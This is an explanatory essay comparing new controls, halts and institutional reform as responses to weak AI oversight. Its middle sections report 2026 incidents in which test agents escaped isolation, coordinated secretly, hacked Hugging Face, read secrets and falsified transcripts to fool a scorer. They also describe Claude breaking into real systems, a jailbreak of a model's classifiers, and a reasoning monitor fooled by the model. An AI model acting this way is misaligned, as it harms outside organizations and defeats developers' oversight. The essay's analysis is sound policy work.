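# Halting AI Development or Reforming the Institutions That Manage It

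## Three answers to inadequate oversight of AI

Companies, governments and international bodies share the work of managing artificial intelligence (AI), which includes deciding which systems to build, testing and releasing them, and writing the rules. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, doubt that these institutions can do this work adequately. If they are right, there are three broad responses. Governments and companies can add new controls, meaning further rules, tests, audits or reporting duties that leave the same people in charge. They can halt development, with the whole industry stopping work on more capable AI, for a while or indefinitely. Or they can reform the institutions by changing who makes the decisions, what powers and incentives those people have, or whom they answer to.

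Suppose a company's safety staff test a new model, find that it sometimes works around its restrictions, and advise against releasing it, but the chief executive releases it anyway. A new control might require the company to have an outside laboratory test its next model and to publish the results. The chief executive would have more information but would still decide whether to release the model. A halt would prevent the company and its rivals from developing a next model at all. A reform would give the release decision to someone else, perhaps the head of safety, through a veto, or a government agency.

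Which of these helps depends on what went wrong. An extra test helps a lot if the executive didn't know about the flaw. In this example the executive did know, so the test adds little unless failing it has consequences. A halt works even if the executive's judgment is hopeless, but it gives up whatever good the better models would have done, and the same executive may still be in charge when it ends. Reform takes time to set up, and the new decision-maker could be no wiser.

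The three answers are sometimes hard to tell apart. Licensing, which requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model, is a reform because it takes the final decision away from the company, even though it resembles an additional control.

Two bills in the US Congress show the contrast. Common Dreams reported that Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, 2026. The bill is almost purely a new control: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The same day, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill that combines a halt with a reform. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though Sanders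 and Casar define it more broadly) and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place.

Some people call for reform without a halt. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) covers one such appeal, for a new world body to oversee AI. Hinton and Bengio did much of the early work behind today's AI models and are often cited in this debate.

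### Who manages AI now

- Company executives and boards make most of the important decisions. In MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt, described governments in April 2026 as mostly leaving development and key decisions to the companies.
- Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the company and with whatever access it grants.
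- National agencies such as NIST write standards and run tests. Congress has done little to rein the industry in, according to an Associated Press report, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.
- US states have moved faster. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September 2026 Gov. Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up its implementation.
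- The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against makers of general-purpose models.
- International forums mostly talk. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to one busy week at the UN in September: a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and three AI company heads briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that organized two of the best-known calls for a halt.

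### Training, computing power and self-improvement

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. The parameters start out random. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Later, the company gives the model tasks, such as programming problems, and adjusts the parameters further to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so even the developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

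All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a standard rule of thumb for the first stage is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total number of FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of text fragments. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each guess and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A good AI chip from 2023 manages perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second in practice, so one chip would need some 475 years. Ten thousand chips would need a little over two weeks.

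More computing power has generally produced more capable models, which is why so many proposals for a halt focus on chips. Software can be copied for free, but ten thousand chips fill a building and draw a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best ones. MIRI considers chips a promising point of control for this reason, but warns that the advantage would shrink if the supply chain spreads out before anyone acts. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods halved the requirement every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow models that once needed eight times that limit. A limit on FLOP therefore has to fall over time, or governments have to restrict the publication of better methods, which MIRI also suggests.

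Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which in turn build better ones. A company has its current model write code, propose experiments and analyze the results, and the stronger model that results takes over the research. Each generation does research faster, which could make progress accelerate out of control, but the remaining improvements may get harder to find, and experiments still need chips. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

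Recursive self-improvement affects the choice among the three answers because a model can do AI research inside the company without ever being sold, so a regulator who controls only releases cannot control the process. It could also leave any institution, old or new, less time to react. Aguirre wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement in particular, along with licensing and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

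### The demand to stop, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable, and inclusive of all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted institutional reforms, namely new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

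Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. Its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also hard to apply because it was a comparison with a product, and nobody knows precisely how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, launched the AI company xAI that same year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had been warning about advanced AI for about two decades, thought the letter asked for too little and did not sign, as Business Insider reported. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) argued from two premises that, if true, make a six-month pause far too short. The first is that it took more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the abilities of 2023, and making superhuman AI safe, if only in the sense that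 it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take half as long. The second is that people usually learn to handle a technology by failing and trying again, but a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky's alternative was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a ceiling on training that moves down as methods improve. They would also be willing to bomb a rogue data center, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. (Researchers at MIRI have since drafted an international agreement for a halt.)

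How reasonable this plan sounds depends heavily on how likely one thinks disaster is. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to extracts from Yudkowsky, granted that it made sense for someone more than 99% sure of doom. But the reader put the risk below 20%, believed most AI experts agreed, and so called the plan "absolutely insane", while still supporting efforts toward a treaty. The disagreement was mainly over what to risk in enforcing a halt, rather than whether states should try to agree on one.

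The next major letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025, dropped both the six months and the comparison with GPT-4. It calls only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Its supporters were unusually mixed, as the headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, suggests. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them.

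The number of signatures is unclear. The statement's website showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the main site of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives 134,015. FLI staff reported almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025, which fits the lower figure somewhat better but doesn't rule out the higher one. "More than 71,000" is consistent with both totals.

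A bigger difficulty is that neither condition specifies a threshold or who would judge whether it has been met. No existing body is responsible for deciding when enough scientists agree or how to measure public buy-in. In March 2026, a coalition that included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies backed nearly the same ban in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, partly fills this gap. It calls for independent overseers with real authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems, but not for a body to rule on the two conditions.

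### What "shutting down AI" can mean

By late 2026, then, people were using similar words for very different proposals. The table runs from the smallest stop to the largest.

| Stop | What would end | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing one model | Sale and use of a model already on the market | Aguirre, in effect, by shutting companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market |
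| Refusing one release | The release; the company keeps the model | Sanders and Casar, through federal review |
| Barring training above a size | Training runs over a set number of FLOP | Yudkowsky, with a limit that falls |
| Temporary industry-wide pause | Training of stronger models, until a date or condition | The 2023 Future of Life Institute letter; Sanders and Casar |
| Conditional ban on superintelligence | Work on superintelligence, until the conditions hold | The 2025 Future of Life Institute statement |
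| Permanent ban on superintelligence | The same work, with no exit condition | Sanders and Casar |
| Permanent end to AI research | Everything | No prominent advocate of a halt |

The first two rows are stop orders that apply to one developer and one model, so the rest of the industry keeps running. The table excludes slowdowns because development continues under them. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 campaign by online video creators, makes this milder demand, calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". So does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written essays in favor of pacing frontier AI development.

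Besides their exit conditions, the two bans on superintelligence differ in how they define it. FLI's definition covers systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's would include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which could cover much less capable systems. On the day they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common label for AI at roughly human level. A regulator could plausibly argue that Sanders and Casar's wording covers such a model, but that would be much harder to argue under FLI's definition.

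As for the last row, nearly all the leading advocates of a halt say what they would keep. The signatories of the 2023 letter said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. MIRI would still allow narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine during a long moratorium. Aguirre makes the fullest case, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would bar general AI that is both highly autonomous and highly capable but keep building "Tool AI" that people can control, and he argues that "we may lose surprisingly little". He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this a real cost.

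Yudkowsky comes closest to the last row. The TIME article allowed one possible exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, but Yudkowsky was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. Closing the large computing clusters would affect current AI services as well as future models, since companies run many of those services on the same kind of hardware.

Several of these proposals need new institutions before they can work. Sanders and Casar's pause ends only when their new agency has rules and a review process. MIRI distinguishes a halt from what it calls an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects and check that others had stopped too. Building the switch could take years, and doesn't require agreement that a halt is necessary. MIRI advises starting with the switch if a halt is not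 yet politically feasible.

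## Why existing oversight is judged inadequate and what new controls can fix

Critics of AI oversight tend to run five complaints together:

- The people who make the decisions profit from speed.
- Outsiders can't see what happens inside the companies.
- Officials lack the staff and expertise to judge what they do see.
- Rules change more slowly than models.
- Competition punishes any company that is careful.

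These complaints require different evidence and different solutions. A reporting rule could greatly reduce secrecy, but it would not help an agency with too few engineers. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from accidents during safety tests, and the best-documented one happened at OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, each using software tools to work through a task on its own, sometimes for days. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

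Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, and they were mostly looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

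OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch the problem earlier:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
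| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, while OpenAI had information that its staff did not put together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though another team had seen it in use weeks before. In June, on-call staff had an alert and knew roughly what had caused it, but apparently had no clear rule for when such behavior should end a test. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led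 to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The delay also harmed OpenAI. After July 13, the agents turned to its internal network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

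Most of OpenAI's repairs are new controls, such as stricter isolation and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff who can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false to pause the activity. The company is also spelling out who may pause or end a test, a small reform of its internal decision-making that leaves the same people in charge of the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations to company leadership, and a board committee oversees safety and security.

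### Similar accidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's model Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left it with access. The earliest case dated from April, but neither company had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

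In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch included evidence of a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic described this in a longer assessment on September 9, which also corrected the July account. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developer does not intend. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward treating real systems as simulated and that Claude had behaved recklessly. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

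The fourth incident was discovered only through preparations for an outside review, and Anthropic's first explanation, published a week after the search began, was wrong on an important point. The error doesn't imply bad faith, since Anthropic corrected it publicly and any rule requiring fast reports will lead to some mistaken ones. But it is a reason not to treat the first report as final.

More cases followed. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around sites' restrictions, and the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations,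 according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

METR has recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases involve more than one company, but they can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody has counted the uneventful runs across the industry. Anthropic has come closest to such a count. Its four incidents involved seven test runs, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Of those transcripts, 9.2 million showed signs of possible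 internet access. Serious accidents of this kind seem to be rare per run, but companies do an enormous number of runs.

### How well the evidence supports each complaint

Secrecy is the best supported of the five. Over the summer, outsiders learned several important facts late, or only because a company chose to tell them. OpenAI set the terms of even the independent investigation, including the dates in scope, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review focused on a single week. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators said that, apart from what they flagged, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment and called the exercise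 an excellent precedent.

A new rule could fix much of this by requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and give investigators access. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. But companies can only report what they have noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. The rule would therefore also need to require companies to monitor for incidents.

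The claim that decision makers cut corners because they profit from speed is harder to establish. Neither August report contains the most direct evidence, a record of executives overruling a safety warning to protect revenue or a launch date, though the outside investigators weren't allowed to look into OpenAI's response. Resuming the tests on July 7 looks hasty, but people who had misunderstood the problem would have done the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", which is a notable admission from the head of Anthropic, even if he presents his own company as an exception. If the complaint is right, a rule helps only insofar as the penalty for breaking it outweighs the profit. Otherwise, someone who doesn't gain from speed has to make the decision, or a halt has to remove the decision altogether.

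Evidence that officials lack expertise would include powers they never use, or conclusions they have copied from the company they oversee. The July investigation gives some idea of the workload. Three specialists could not read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made errors and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. A government office would face the same problem, probably with fewer specialists. Reporting rules can't create expertise, which takes money and hiring, although a rule can make companies pay for outside auditors.

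A serious incident that escapes a law because legislators wrote it with earlier products in mind would be strong evidence for the complaint that rules are too slow. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, may have such a gap. The Next Web pointed out that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and the model behind most of the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never sold. Legislators can close a particular gap with an amendment, but they can't easily foresee the next one. A more lasting fix would be an institutional reform that lets an agency update the technical details without going back to the legislature. A halt would also work, by giving the rules time to catch up.

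The evidence on competition is mixed. This complaint would be supported if careful companies lost ground, or if companies dropped safeguards because rivals had. However, OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the attack, and Anthropic temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Neither company cited a legal order, so competition evidently leaves room for short pauses. But both acted after embarrassing discoveries, and a few weeks' delay is a weak test of whether one company would hold back alone for a year. A rule that binds all competitors can fix this problem within the territory it covers, but it can't bind developers in countries that haven't adopted it.

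### What the state laws and the EU AI Act require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes the state AI statutes as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, without conferring a power to interrupt a running system. The California and New York laws fit that description, and the EU's rules go further:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
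|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, on a similar definition | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties generally start at $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Document the model; for the most powerful ones, also test them, reduce serious risks and secure them |
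| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Left to the company | How much risk to accept and when to stop | Much the same | Which safety measures to use, subject to the Commission's review |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

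SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it applied in July, but lawyers could plausibly disagree about whether it required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The closest other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. However, these were small-scale trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

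A new control can fix this ambiguity by adding unauthorized access to outside systems to the list. The small fine may be a bigger weakness. California's maximum for one violation is two and a half times what the six-day investigation used in AI credits, so a large developer would hardly notice it. The reputational damage from being caught might matter more than the fine.

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The most visible response from American states relied on more traditional legal tools. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, The Next Web reported, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Such demands can uncover what happened, but only after the fact and one company at a time.

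The European Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

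Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, so nearly five months after the attack the strongest of these laws had produced no penalty. Some of that delay reflects ordinary care in a first case, and the threat of a large fine may already have changed how the companies behave.

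The Commission's legal case could still fail because the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers internal testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case looks somewhat stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. SB 53 is better designed in this respect because it explicitly addresses internal use. The EU could amend the AI Act to do the same without changing who makes the decisions.

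### The case for stopping at new controls

New controls are quick to introduce. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes to their monitoring within about six weeks of disclosing their incidents, and no legislature could have set up a new agency in that time. Controls are also fairly easy to reverse. A regulator can drop a test that proves useless, but closing a new agency or restarting an industry after a halt is much harder. People can also improve controls with experience, because they can usually learn from an accident which safeguard was missing.

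The incidents offer some support for this view. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that isolating its test environments as intended would have prevented its own incidents. Both claims are believable, but they come from the companies, and OpenAI improved its monitor after learning about this attack. Anthropic's results also give reason for caution. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its incidents, but one set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

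Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have given this position its best-known theoretical defense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, they distinguish between better AI methods, useful products and adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but people and organizations change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows a similar path, society will have time to notice harms and respond.

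Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things in the world. That power depends heavily on the access people give the system, so familiar safeguards such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cutoffs can do much to limit it. Since nobody can predict AI's course with confidence, they prefer measures that would help under many futures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defenses in the places an attacker would target. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved actors, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few not making mistakes.

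The July attack partly fits this picture, since Hugging Face's defenses detected and stopped the intrusion, the damage was limited, and improvements followed. But slow adoption offered no protection, because the main model did its damage from inside the laboratory, before any customer had adopted it. The agents also acquired access that nobody had meant to give them, which weakens the claim that people control a system's power by controlling its permissions. A defender could reply that OpenAI's safeguards were poor and that better ones would restore that control. The accidents at other companies make that reply less convincing, though Anthropic's began with an open connection that ordinary care would have closed.

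For those who expect rapid recursive self-improvement, a more basic objection is that learning from accidents works only if the accidents stay small and leave enough time between them for repairs. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. If so, the methods can improve without public adoption. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and defenders would also have stronger AI by then, but it doesn't have to be exactly right to undermine the argument for learning from accidents.

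Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that there will be many more warning shots and that most will be manageable. The disagreement is about what happens as agents become more capable, which the 2026 incidents can't settle because they show only how agents behaved at one level of ability.

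Narrower evidence suggests that technical controls alone are not enough. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security won't by itself prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's own timeline suggests that staff can also fail to act on a warning. On June 27 the monitoring raised an alert, but the people who received it let the test run. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses that failure, but the company set the rule itself and its own staff enforce it. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements to stop a system.

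## Who can order AI development to stop today

Anyone who wants to stop an AI model, or the work on a new one, needs the authority to give the order, evidence that justifies it and a practical means of carrying it out. They also need a rule for restarting, because otherwise the stop lasts until whoever ordered it changes their mind. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses a similar list but adds the question of whose knowledge counts, which matters when a company and a government disagree about how dangerous a model is.

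In the United States, nobody currently has all of this for a halt of the whole industry. Several bodies can stop part of it:

| Who | What they can stop now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's executives and board | Their own training runs, releases and running models | Rivals carry on |
| The executive branch | Foreign access to a particular model, through export controls | Doubtful legal fit, and no clear power over training |
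| Congress | Nothing until it passes a law, which could then cover almost any of this | Too few votes |
| Courts | Conduct that breaks existing law | Someone has to sue and prove a violation |
| Local governments | Construction of a data center in their area | Developers can build elsewhere |

Companies have the clearest authority, and some have promised to use it. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. As Perez recounts, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. This may well be consistent with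 the framework, since failing to rule out that a model has reached the Critical level is different from finding that it has. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

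Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model "until further notice". The requirement applied worldwide and included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

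Lutnick cited laws that restrict exports of civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain the specific danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes a fuller explanation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the danger was on the level of a working cyberweapon.

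Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor, already known and discoverable with other public models. It argued that holding every company to the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

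Access returned in stages:

- On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed under the restrictions.
- On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
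- On July 1, Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

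The technical evidence that came out later mostly favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they don't settle whether a short withdrawal was reasonable on June 12, when officials had just seen one safeguard fail and couldn't be sure what else a determined attacker might get out of the model.

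The restart rule is easier to criticize, because no one outside the negotiations knew what it was, and a company can hardly aim for a standard that officials work out during the talks. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick on June 18 which criteria would end the restriction, who in the administration would decide, and whether the department had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard.

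### How far export controls reach

The Commerce Department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without the usual public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

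Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but sees a weakness in it, since export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Someone using Fable 5 from abroad sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's parameters stay on the servers. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to such use. A Harvard Law Review blog essay similarly argues that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it under the current rules. The June dispute left these questions open because Anthropic complied and the controls ended after 18 days.

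The larger problem for anyone who wants to halt development, though, is that Lutnick's letter restricted only who could use two finished models. Anthropic was still free to train a successor, and a company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. The letter might have slowed research somewhat by cutting off foreign employees, but Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the people needed to fix the safeguards.

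### OpenAI's delay and Executive Order 14,409

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 without receiving any order. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the company gave access to around 20 organizations on June 26 but made clear that it didn't want such arrangements to become normal. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

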